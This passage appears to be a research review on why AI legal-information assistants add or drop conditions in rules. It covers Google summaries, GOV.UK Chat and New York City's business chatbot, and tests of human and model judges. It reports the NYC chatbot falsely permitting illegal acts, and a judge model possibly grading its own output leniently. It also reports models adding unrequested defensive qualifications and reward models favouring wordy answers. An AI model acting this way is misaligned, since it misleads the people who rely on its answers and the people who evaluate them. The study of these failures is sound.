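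Pennsylvania had no statewide disclosure rule. Legal AI Governance's *Pennsylvania*, last checked in April 2026, lists the advisory opinion, a policy for judges and court staff, and one federal judge's standing order. The law firm Montgomery McCracken's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Legal Practice* also says there is no statewide rule. In November 2026, a committee that advises the state's Supreme Court was still considering a rule on verifying AI material in filings (Couloumbis, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, 2026).

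Disclosure requirements for AI use do vary by judge. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists a November 2025 order by a magistrate judge in the Middle District of Pennsylvania. It required the people filing in one case to name any generative AI tool they used, identify the parts it wrote and certify that a person had checked them. Google's summary applied the requirement to every court in the state, when a correct short answer would have been that no statewide rule exists but some judges require disclosure.

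The wording of each document is on record, as is Google's link to Paxton's post, but the origin of the error is inferred. Brian Alenduff, the consultant who maintains the Legal AI Governance tracker, investigated, and Above the Law reports that he "believes" the error began with the post. Because the wording is identical, Google's summary very likely drew on the post or a copy of it. Another company, Twinladder, published the same language, and nobody has established whether Twinladder's text came from Paxton or from Google.

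How Paxton arrived at the claim is also unknown. Someone may have misread the opinion or mistaken one judge's order for a state rule, or a language model may have written the sentence. The case therefore shows only that a model passed on an addition, not that a model invented it.

### How often search summaries go beyond their sources

A single wrong summary doesn't show how often errors occur, because nobody counted the correct summaries. A broader audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), compared 98,020 claims from 7,491 of Google's summaries with the pages they cited. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews Legal Risks Raise New Enterprise Governance Questions*.

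The audit uses the label "Omitted" for claims whose substance none of the cited pages address, although these claims are closer to additions than to omissions. The automated checker seems dependable, because its labels matched human reviewers' on 98 of 100 claims. In both mistakes, it rated the claim as better supported than it was.

An auditor using this method would have passed the Pennsylvania summary, because Paxton's post supports the claim. To catch such an error, the auditor would also have to compare the summary with the official text.

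Rates of this kind also vary widely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's summaries on medical questions. Only about half of their 24,060 statements could be scored against a cited page. Software judged 53% of those unsupported, and the researchers lowered the estimate to about 43% because the software was stricter than human coders. The gap between 11% and 43% may come from the subject, the choice of searches or the standard of support. Neither figure is specific to legal rules, so neither measures how often Google's summaries add conditions or steps to them.

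### An assistant that more often leaves things out

GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions from the British government's published guidance, seems to leave out conditions and steps more often than it adds them. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which the developers credited to their own changes and better underlying models. More than 10,000 people had asked over 26,000 questions in two public pilots.

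Subject experts and automated tools rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The developers remarked that inaccurate answers often deal with only some parts of a question. That points to omission, although "often" could mean anything from a large minority of the errors to nearly all of them.

GOV.UK Chat's design makes omissions plausible. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the model has clear instructions to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The system is designed to give a partial answer when the guidance does not cover the whole question. A similar instruction also led Llama to leave things out in Mohammadi's experiment.

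The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer.

During development, the team assessed answers for groundedness (whether they kept to the retrieved guidance), factual accuracy and completeness. But the published accuracy figure is a single number. Separate results for groundedness and completeness would show how many of the remaining errors are additions. The assessors also compare answers with guidance, not legislation.

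### A chatbot that denied real duties

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand its rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it often told people they could do things the law forbids. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy for people on low incomes. It also told users that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits.

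In *New York City's AI chatbot*, Offenhartz (2024) found more errors of this kind days after the first reports. The chatbot wrongly answered that businesses did not have to compost and that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. These answers remove a legal duty, which is the reverse of the Pennsylvania error.

When Offenhartz asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, the chatbot replied that it could, then added that the restaurant should assess the damage and inform its customers. No such permission exists, and a restaurant owner could easily read the two added steps as conditions of a real rule.

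The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. THE CITY (2024) reported that, by early April 2024, the page told users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice. The city also improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions that the chatbot would take. Even so, an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) found that the chatbot seemed unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and announced plans to shut it down to save money. By 4 February, the city had taken it offline.

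The reporters were looking for harmful answers, so their examples do not show how often the chatbot was wrong or whether it removed duties more often than it added them. News coverage may also favour cases where a chatbot says something illegal is allowed, because a business that acts on such an answer breaks the law, which makes a clear story and may bring a complaint or a fine. If the chatbot invents a step instead, a business that follows it may never learn of the mistake.

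## Why readers and automated judges miss additions

People who check answers often miss additions, and so do the judge models that researchers use to grade answers in bulk. When Mohammadi replaced one judge model with a stronger one, the share of correctly answered points flagged as containing an unsupported claim rose from 25% to 56% for the same answers.

### Proving that a condition is absent

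An added condition is harder to catch than a contradiction because ruling it out means searching everywhere it could appear, while one sentence can be enough to prove a contradiction. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that they have 30 days to appeal a bankruptcy court's decision. Anyone who opens Rule 8002 will find the 14-day deadline near the top and see the error. If the chatbot instead gives the correct 14 days but adds that more than $5,000 must be in dispute, a reader who came to check the deadline will find it correct and probably stop there. To confirm that there is no such minimum, they would have to read the rest of Rule 8002, then the other bankruptcy rules and perhaps the statute behind them.

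The invented condition also looks normal, because laws often contain thresholds, notice periods and exemptions, and some American states do limit the savings of people who receive food assistance. Citing a real rule makes an invented condition look even more reliable, as when Westlaw's research tool cited one for its false claim about bankruptcy deadlines.

Readers do discover some additions. An appellant who trusts an invented 60-day deadline will learn of the mistake when the court rejects the appeal. But if an appellant sends the other side an unnecessary letter, the court will accept the appeal as usual, and the appellant may conclude that the letter was needed.

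People seem to need feedback to learn that an assistant is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them, usually in a conversation with a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbots 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. When they didn't, they followed the helpful chatbots 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. Jones and colleagues concluded that without feedback, a chatbot's record made no difference.

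The questions were puzzles, and the bad advice was completely wrong, so the percentages do not apply directly to legal answers. Feedback probably matters for legal answers too. Like the participants who never saw the correct answers, someone who obeys a needless requirement does not find out that the advice was wrong.

### Wrong suggestions and trained caseworkers

Professional knowledge offers only limited protection. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for SNAP, the food assistance programme. The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 difficult multiple-choice questions on California's SNAP rules. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and auditors who had checked SNAP cases for errors revised them and verified the answers.

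Each caseworker answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Gosciak and colleagues chose the suggestions in advance so that each of these 94 caseworkers had a chatbot with one of ten accuracy levels, from 53% to 100%.

The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) averaged 57%, and those with the most accurate (96% to 100%) averaged 76%. Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, because the questions were hard and the chatbots' correct suggestions were useful.

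The harm shows up in individual questions. For 35 of them, the researchers had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion, and they compared how often caseworkers chose the right answer:

| | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

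On the easy questions, three-quarters of the control group's answers were right, compared with 30% among caseworkers shown an incorrect suggestion. Many caseworkers evidently gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. But the result rests on only four questions, and the researchers had picked the most plausible incorrect suggestion they could find for each. The questions were also called easy because the control group did well on them, not necessarily because the underlying rules were clear-cut.

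The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. Their years of experience were only weakly linked to their scores. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

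In a multiple-choice test, a chatbot's suggestion is either right or wrong. If the chatbot picked the right option but added an invented condition, a caseworker who followed it would still get the mark. The experiment therefore measures how people respond when the chatbot suggests the wrong option. Caseworkers may find an addition harder to resist, because the part of the answer they recognise is correct.

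Open-ended answers also leave more room for additions. Gosciak and colleagues tested a real chatbot, built for caseworkers by the company Nava, on 89 of the questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. It got 85% right in multiple choice and 76% right in its own words. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the ambiguity of open-ended questions, which can lead to irrelevant details.

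A direct test would give caseworkers the text of a rule and one of two faulty answers. One answer would state the wrong deadline, and the other would give the right deadline but add an invented minimum. Comparing how many caseworkers found each error would show whether additions are harder to spot.

### Longer and more detailed answers

An addition makes an answer longer and more specific, and several experiments suggest that people trust such answers more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Among the 179 people in the experiments that varied explanation length, longer explanations increased confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models tested (GPT-3.5, Google's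 PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old, but the finding is more about the readers than the models.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of detail in AI responses. The 304 participants rated how much they believed or agreed with a statement, read an AI response and then rated the statement again. Low-detail responses had one fact, one citation and at most one statistic, while high-detail responses had at least two of each. People changed sides more often after high-detail responses than after low-detail ones, and their ratings moved about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a scale of 0 to 100.

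People were also more likely to change sides after a response in plain, neutral language than after one with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Responses full of phrases like "undoubtedly" had no such advantage over hesitant ones. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model wrote in the neutral tone by default, so an invented condition in an ordinary answer would usually be in that tone too. However, the AI was always right in the factual half of the experiment, so the results show that detail is persuasive but not whether false detail is equally persuasive.

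*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how much it persuaded people. Longer answers were also more personalised, so the analysis could not fully separate the effects of length and personalisation. In any case, a single added condition lengthens an answer very little, and it may affect trust mainly by making the answer look precise.

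People also have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones in general. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) rated answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The difference was statistically reliable, but correctness explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

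### Sources and warnings

Showing the source helps with some errors. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Kim and colleagues had found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations that highlighted inconsistencies with the data lowered people's ratings of incorrect statements.

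Highlighting works best when the source contains a passage that conflicts with the answer. If a chatbot gives 30 days and the rule gives 14, software can mark both numbers. But if the chatbot invents a minimum, the source has no matching passage to mark. To flag the claim as unsupported, the software would have to search the text as a careful reader would.

Readers do not check AI-generated answers reliably, even when they have the complete source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged whether such answers were correct. Those given the full document were right 85.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% for those given passages selected by software and 80.8% for those helped by a language model. The differences between the groups could be due to chance.

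Many readers may never check an AI's answers. When the British government's designers tested early versions of GOV.UK Chat, some users believed its answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought that only their own badly worded questions could cause errors, or that they would notice any inaccuracy. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the series of short messages the team then added to explain that the assistant can present incorrect information confidently. After this change, just under 80% of research participants understood that its answers could be inaccurate, a much higher share than in earlier tests, although the team had asked the question in a slightly different way.

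Readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence to doubt, so GOV.UK Chat also links to the pages each answer is based on, under the heading "Check this answer". Its designers expected the links to make "any major differences" clear. But readers could easily miss a difference as small as an extra condition added to a correct rule.

### Testing a judge against a person

Researchers who have thousands of answers to grade cannot read them all, so they often use a judge model and compare a sample of its verdicts with a person's. Mohammadi did this three times. In each round, Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, then measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

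$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Round | What changed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No verdict for added claims | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
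| 2 | New verdict for added claims | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Clearer rules on what counts as a claim | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |

In the second round, the graders agreed on 60% of the parts. The reported kappa of 0.45 implies that they would have agreed on about 27% by chance alone, so they did 33 points better than chance, out of a possible 73.

The graders' agreement was high in the first round partly because the marking scheme required them to decide little more than whether the model had answered each part, which both found easy. They disagreed only twice, both times over an answer with an extra claim, which the scheme did not cover. Mohammadi added a verdict for such answers, and agreement fell because the graders now had to make a harder distinction.

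The human labeller, Mohammadi, also made mistakes. Of the 12 disagreements with the judge in the second round, Mohammadi attributed five to his or her own labelling errors and three to added claims that the judge had missed. The other four were borderline cases involving advice, emphasis or stronger wording. In the third round, the judge missed three strengthened answers, Mohammadi wrongly flagged three close paraphrases, the judge had the better reading of two parts, and two other cases were borderline.

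The figures are imprecise because each round had only 30 parts. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 0.45 is about 0.24 in either direction, so the rise to 0.52 could easily be chance. The fall from 0.89 is probably too large to be chance, although each round used a different sample of answers.

### The same answers under a stronger judge

Mohammadi's main results used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Four days after collecting the answers, Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade them again:

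| | Added claims, Haiku as judge | Added claims, Sonnet as judge | Gaps filled, Haiku as judge | Gaps filled, Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku's answers, default prompt | 25% | 56% | 71% | 85% |
| Llama's answers, default prompt | 26% | 41% | 90% | 93% |
| Haiku's answers, instructed | 2% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama's answers, instructed | 8% | 19% | 6% | 9% |

"Added claims" are unsupported claims attached to points that the reference material covered, and "gaps filled" are claims about points that it did not cover. The judges differed much more on added claims than on gaps filled, which fits the pattern in the hand labels. A judge can easily see that a model has answered a question the material leaves open, but has more difficulty noticing that a correct answer goes slightly too far.

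The instruction reduced additions under both judges, but the measured rate of additions depended on the judge. With Sonnet as the judge, more than half of the covered points in Haiku's default answers had an added claim.

Sonnet's figure of 56% may be wrong. In the third round of hand labels, Sonnet agreed with Mohammadi on 22 of 30 parts, only slightly more than Haiku's 20. That round covered only answers written under the instruction, so no person has checked the 56%. The hand labels do show that Haiku missed real additions, so its figure of 25% is probably too low.

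The choice of judge can also decide which model looks better. Mohammadi calculated how often each model either answered a point from the material alone or correctly made no claim about it. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku's default answers scored 10 percentage points higher than Llama's (95% interval: 1 to 19). With Sonnet as the judge, they scored 2 points lower, with an interval from 11 points lower to 8 points higher, so neither model was clearly ahead.

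Haiku may have judged its own writing leniently. Switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised the added-claim rate by 31 points for Haiku's default answers and by 15 points for Llama's. But Haiku and Llama write differently, and Haiku's additions may have been harder to spot. The two judges come from Anthropic, so they may both miss additions that a judge from another company would catch.

### A score that flagged every answer

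A standard faithfulness score can also get these difficult verdicts wrong. RAGAS, which calculates the share of an answer's statements that the supplied text supports, marked down all 20 of the hand-labelled answers described earlier, including the five clean ones.

If any score below 1 counts as a fault, RAGAS matched Mohammadi's assessment of 15 of the 20 answers. A program that flagged every answer would do equally well, because 15 of the answers were faulty. The kappa is 0 because the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 75%. Mohammadi's own judge matched the assessment of 19 of the 20, but its task was only to detect whether each answer contained any fault.

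Lowering the passing mark does not solve the problem, because a faulty answer can score higher than a clean one. Suppose a clean answer makes four statements, one of which is "I don't have that information". RAGAS counts that sentence as unsupported, so the answer scores 0.75. A faulty answer with nine correct statements and one invented condition scores 0.90. Any passing mark low enough to accept the clean answer also accepts the faulty one. Mohammadi found that no passing mark separated clean answers from faulty ones in the real sample either.

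RAGAS can still be a reasonable measure of whether an answer stays within its source, but its score does not distinguish a model's admission that it doesn't know from a rule it invented.

### When a judge is too strict

The judges described so far mostly missed additions, but a judge can also penalise correct detail. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on South Korea's fire-safety laws. It includes 876 questions from the public with the National Fire Agency's replies. GPT-4o graded models' answers right or wrong by comparing them with these replies, and two of the researchers checked its grades on answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

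The judge and the researchers agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge failed an answer that the researchers considered correct in 10.8% of cases, and passed one that they considered wrong in only 0.9%. It therefore rejected about 15% of the correct answers. GPT-4o's answers would score 62% by the judge's grading and 72% by the researchers'.

In one example, someone asked whether any parts of an open-air vehicle ramp could do without fire detectors. The official reply was that the ramp might qualify under an exemption for places such as barns, where outside air flows through, and that the person should consult the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place from the technical standard, including the one in the official reply. The automated judge marked the answer as wrong, but the researchers accepted it.

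Chae and colleagues believe that the judge tended to penalise answers that were more specific than a short official reply. The seven extra exemptions are real, so a checker with the whole standard would find support for them. But the judge's verdict is easier to defend than the researchers suggest. The question was about ramps, and the answer presented exemptions for bathrooms and foundries as if they applied to ramps. It also overstated the official reply by turning a cautious "may" into a definite exemption.

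Elsewhere in the paper, Chae and colleagues explain the judge's strictness differently, saying it failed correct answers for having too little detail. Each explanation could be true of some answers, but they do not report how many errors had each cause. The 10.8% therefore does not measure how often judges mistake correct detail for additions.

The judge also accepted a wrong procedural step that the researchers rejected. A questioner asked when a military building needed its first fire inspection if the date of its approval for use was unknown. The official reply referred them to the Ministry of National Defence, but the model suggested asking the fire authorities.

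Mohammadi's judge and the Korean judge had different tasks, which may explain why they erred in opposite directions. Mohammadi's judge had to find small additions in answers that were mostly right, and it missed some. The Korean judge compared answers with a short reference and wrongly failed some that differed from it. A benchmark like CitizenQuery-UK, which also uses short references but has a small judge model, could have both problems.

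### An invented threshold in a case summary

A more controlled test of a judge is to put a known error into a text and check whether the judge detects it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of 1,414 true-or-false items based on Korean court decisions, does this for several kinds of error. In one item, the Supreme Court had held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The summary given to the models wrongly reduced this capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold. It also stated that the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court's reasoning, which the Supreme Court had rejected.

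The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted the summary. The threshold closely resembles an invented condition in a regulation, because it replaces a broader judgement with an official-looking number. However, the item concerns a court decision, and courts weigh facts in a way that a clear-cut rule does not require.

A.X 3.1 Light's overall results also weaken the example. On items with fabricated content, it scored 0.331 on a measure that averages performance on true and false statements. A model that gave the same answer to every item in an evenly split set would score about 0.33, so A.X 3.1 Light's mistake may reveal little about how convincing the threshold was. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.933 on the same items.

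The benchmark also provides some evidence that omissions are harder to detect than additions. Across 13 models, scores averaged about 0.71 for fabricated content but 0.45 for omissions. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.533 on omissions. In an item based on the same mortgage case, Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that had the right conclusion but left out much of the court's reasoning.

The comparison has limits, because the fabricated items include non-existent citations and facts that contradict the decision, which are easier to detect than an added condition that the source text doesn't mention. But it still suggests that a judge needs separate tests for additions and omissions, since accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

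### Checks on the judge

Mohammadi recommends comparing an automated judge with blind human labels for each type of verdict, because high overall agreement can hide poor performance on additions. For legal answers, the labellers should know the relevant law. At least two people should label the answers separately, because Mohammadi's own labels contained errors that a second person might have caught.

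A random sample will often contain too few additions to test a judge. If 2% of points have an added claim, a sample of 100 points will contain about two. Researchers can label extra answers that the judge flagged, but they also need plenty that it passed, because those will include the additions it missed. They can also insert invented conditions into correct answers, as *TriBench-Ko* does with summaries, and count how many the judge finds. Some correct answers should contain true details that are missing from the reference, to show whether the judge is too strict.

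Researchers should report results under more than one judge, preferably from different companies. If the judges disagree about which model adds more, as Haiku and Sonnet did about which model performed better, the ranking is not reliable. Agreement is reassuring but does not replace human labels, because the judges may all miss the same additions.

Researchers need to repeat the human check whenever they change the judge or the marking rules. If Mohammadi had kept quoting the kappa of 0.89 after introducing the verdict for added claims, readers would have thought the judge was far more reliable on additions than it was.

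## Explanations for why models add material

No study has established why models add conditions and steps to rules. Five explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same answer. They predict different patterns of additions, so experiments could tell them apart.

### Similar rules in memory

Rules on the same subject are often similar, so a model with a weak memory of the deadline for bankruptcy appeals may complete its answer with part of a better-known rule, such as the 60-day deadline in Rule 4.

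If this is the cause, additions should resemble real provisions of related laws. They should also be more common for obscure laws than for famous ones, and less common when the prompt contains the rule. The models that attributed deadlines in the Saudi regulations to the Saudi statute fit this pattern.

Additions are harder to explain when the model has been given the rule, because it doesn't need to supply missing text. Memory could still interfere with the supplied text, but researchers can also mistakenly attribute material from that text to memory. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support clinical claims with exact quotations from reference material. The quotations that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When a judge model searched everything Claude had read, the share rose to 85.1%. Checking only the quotations would therefore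 have overestimated how much came from memory.

To get a clearer answer on whether models carry conditions from one rule to another, researchers could train a model on invented laws in which one rule has an odd condition, such as a duty to give notice on a Tuesday, and a neighbouring rule has none. They would then ask the model about the neighbouring rule. If its answers included the Tuesday condition, and those of a model without this training never did, the condition must have come from the other rule.

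### Secondary sources that present good practice as duty

Some secondary sources present good practice as a legal requirement, and a model can learn such advice in training or find it in a search. If this explains the additions, they should be mostly extra steps, and their wording should often match a published page. Limiting searches to official texts should remove the additions that come from search results, but not those that the model learned in training.

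The clearest evidence is Google's summary of Pennsylvania's supposed disclosure rule, but that is only one case. The explanation is also hard to refute because developers rarely publish their training data and a researcher who finds no matching page may have missed one.

Researchers could trace whether added material comes from commentary by putting an unusual condition in an invented commentary and leaving it out of all the rules. To test whether it comes from search results, they could give a model the official text with and without a vendor's page that contains an invented step. If the step appears only in the answers written with the vendor's page, that page is the source.

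### Training that rewards long answers

Developers often train models on comparisons between answers. If the preferred answers are usually longer, a model can learn to write more than a question needs. An extra exception or step makes an answer longer and makes it look more complete.

Preferred answers tend to be longer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found this in comparisons of clinical answers, though the longer answers were not necessarily safer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites earlier research that attributed much of the measured gain from preference training to length.

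Training against a marking checklist can have the same effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a study in which 90.2% of the marks were for content that an answer should include. Answers that met more of those criteria tended to be longer, but meeting the criteria about what to leave out was not linked to length. A model trained this way is rewarded more for mentioning a possible exception than for leaving it out.

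In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and judge models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Across the five features tested, which also included jargon and vagueness, their choices conflicted with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases.

One of the paper's examples looks very much like an addition. The short answer states that regular exercise improves health. The longer one specifies exercise "for at least 30 minutes daily" and says only that people "may experience" the benefits. The rewriting was supposed to change the length, but it also added a condition and a hedge. A reward model that favours such answers could teach a model to add qualifications to a rule that has none.

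*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured verbosity, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalised it. A model trained with one that penalises verbosity might leave out real conditions instead of adding unsupported ones.

### How much extra text models write

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, which measures unnecessary length. It has 304 prompts that need only a short reply: 60 unclear or nearly empty messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a line of code. Each prompt has a shortest sufficient answer, and the score is the number of extra characters:

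$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\ L - B)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the model's answer and $B$ is the length of the shortest sufficient one. For "Who wrote 1984?", the shortest answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so it scores 12. A model's overall score is the average of its median scores in the three categories.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest overall score of the 76 models, at 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 scored 87. Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 among the 57 models with known dates. That accounts for about 4% of the variation and could be due to chance. On factual questions, GPT-5 was more concise than GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a median of 8.5 extra characters against 36.

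YapBench shows that many models write more than a question needs, but it does not show that they invent what they add, because Borisov and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the extra material. Some of it was correct, such as the facts about Jupiter's size that several models added when asked for the largest planet. None of the YapBench categories covers legal rules.

An older study, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), links answer length to uncertainty. The researchers asked 14 models questions with answers of up to three words and told them to be as concise as possible. They called longer replies "verbosity compensation", by analogy with people who talk around a question when they are unsure. GPT-4o gave longer replies 29% of the time on average across five sets of questions. The 50% in the paper's abstract is for one set, on books and film scripts.

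Wordy answers were usually worse than concise ones. Averaged over all models and datasets, they contained about 12 percentage points less of the correct answer. Uncertainty rose with answer length in the four models for which the researchers measured it. Some wordy answers listed several possibilities. For example, when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes.

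A model that is unsure of a rule might list likely conditions. That would support the memory explanation, because the extra length would come from weak knowledge rather than a reward for writing more. But difficult questions could independently make answers both longer and less accurate, and the models are now old.

If rewards for length cause additions, changing the reward should change how often they occur. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages the model's score over the number of tokens, so that a longer answer has less of an advantage. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same preferences, one with this correction and one without, and count the additions each makes to clean rules. They should also count omissions, in case the corrected model adds less only because it writes less.

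### Learned caution

A model may also learn that unqualified statements on risky subjects attract criticism. It would then add hedges, exceptions and safeguards to legal answers, particularly when the context suggests that someone will check them. But caution is a poor explanation for additions that loosen a rule, such as a 60-day deadline in place of a 14-day one.

The best evidence comes from a study of scientific writing. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the qualifications in each revision that the original paragraph did not support.

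In paragraphs that analysed results, the authors' originals had 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words. GPT-4o's rewrites had the same rate and Claude Opus 5.5's were close at 0.08, but GPT-5.5's had 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra's had 1.30. In one case, a paper's readability scores confirmed that one set of summaries simplified its material more, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

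The request in the prompt strongly affected how often models added unsupported qualifications. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model added more than the authors had. The rate was highest when the prompt asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, GPT-6 Astra still added them at about 80% of its rate under the reviewer prompt.

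Few of the added qualifications were false. Two doctoral students checked 60 of them against the full papers, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. A redundant qualification in a science paper mostly wastes the reader's time, but in a rule it can do more harm by implying an exception.

Liao and colleagues also found that AI reviewers rewarded this caution. When they removed the qualifying wording from 144 rewritten paragraphs, the average overall score fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. Lost content may explain part of the drop, since scores fell further where the researchers had cut more words. Still, a developer who used such reviewers in training could teach a model to add qualifications. Caution and rewards for complete-looking answers may therefore be closely connected, although the experiment cannot show which part of training caused the behaviour.

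It also does not show that models are especially cautious about law. In medicine, another high-risk subject, *Preferred, Not Safer* found that models rarely responded cautiously, such as by refusing or referring the case to someone else, even in longer cases, where errors were more common. Refusing or referring a case is different from adding a qualification, so the finding is only weak evidence against caution as an explanation.

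Researchers could test these explanations directly by presenting the same sentence to a model as a government regulation and as a board game rule. If models add material because training rewarded longer answers, they should add about as much to both, but if they add it out of caution, they should add more to the regulation. Models might also add more to the regulation because they remember real ones, so researchers should also vary whether the prompt says that a lawyer will check the answer. Only the caution explanation implies that models would invent more exceptions after this warning.

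### Prompts that never ask the model to stay within the text

People who ask about a rule rarely say whether they want only what the text says or anything that might help. A model may treat the text as a starting point and add anything that seems useful. If this explanation is right, a clear instruction to stay within the text should remove most additions.

In Mohammadi's experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt greatly reduced unsupported claims. The prompt explains why a model adds material at all, but not where a particular condition comes from or why the model adds that one rather than another.

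Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking a model about the same clean rule in four ways: with no instruction, with a request to be brief, with a request to be accurate, and with an instruction to use only the text. If a tendency to write long answers is the main cause, the request for brevity should remove most additions. If caution is the cause, the request for accuracy may increase them, as it did in the science paragraphs. If models add material because they haven't been instructed to stay within the text, only the last instruction should make much difference.

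### Does regulatory wording trigger fabrication?

In *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, Varga (2026) proposes that regulatory wording leads models to fabricate. Compliance documents often mention an authority, a decision number and a web address together, so a question in that style may prompt a model to supply all three. The question also implies that a record should exist. Varga suggests three further causes: training rewards authoritative answers, a compliance answer looks inadequate without a source, and official phrasing is so familiar that a model can produce it fluently whether or not the content is true.

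The study did not test any of these mechanisms. Varga asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o seven questions about each of 100 Hungarian companies and requested a source every time. Software then tried to reach the 2,062 sources the models gave. It classified 56.8% of the sources for questions about regulatory proceedings and fines as fabricated, compared with 37.6% for questions about company registration. However, questions about data-protection and security audits, which also sound regulatory, had the lowest rate, at 26%.

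The questions differed in subject as well as wording, and some companies may have had no proceedings or fines to report. About a sixth of the "fabricated" sources were on websites that denied access or rejected the request, so some of those pages may exist. Because Claude supplied 91% of the sources, the results mainly reflect one model.

A broken web address does not show whether a model described a rule correctly. The proposal is still a conjecture about additions because its data cover a different error. Researchers could test it by keeping the rule the same and changing only the question, from "What must I do?" to "What are my compliance obligations?"

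### Science summaries that lose their qualifiers

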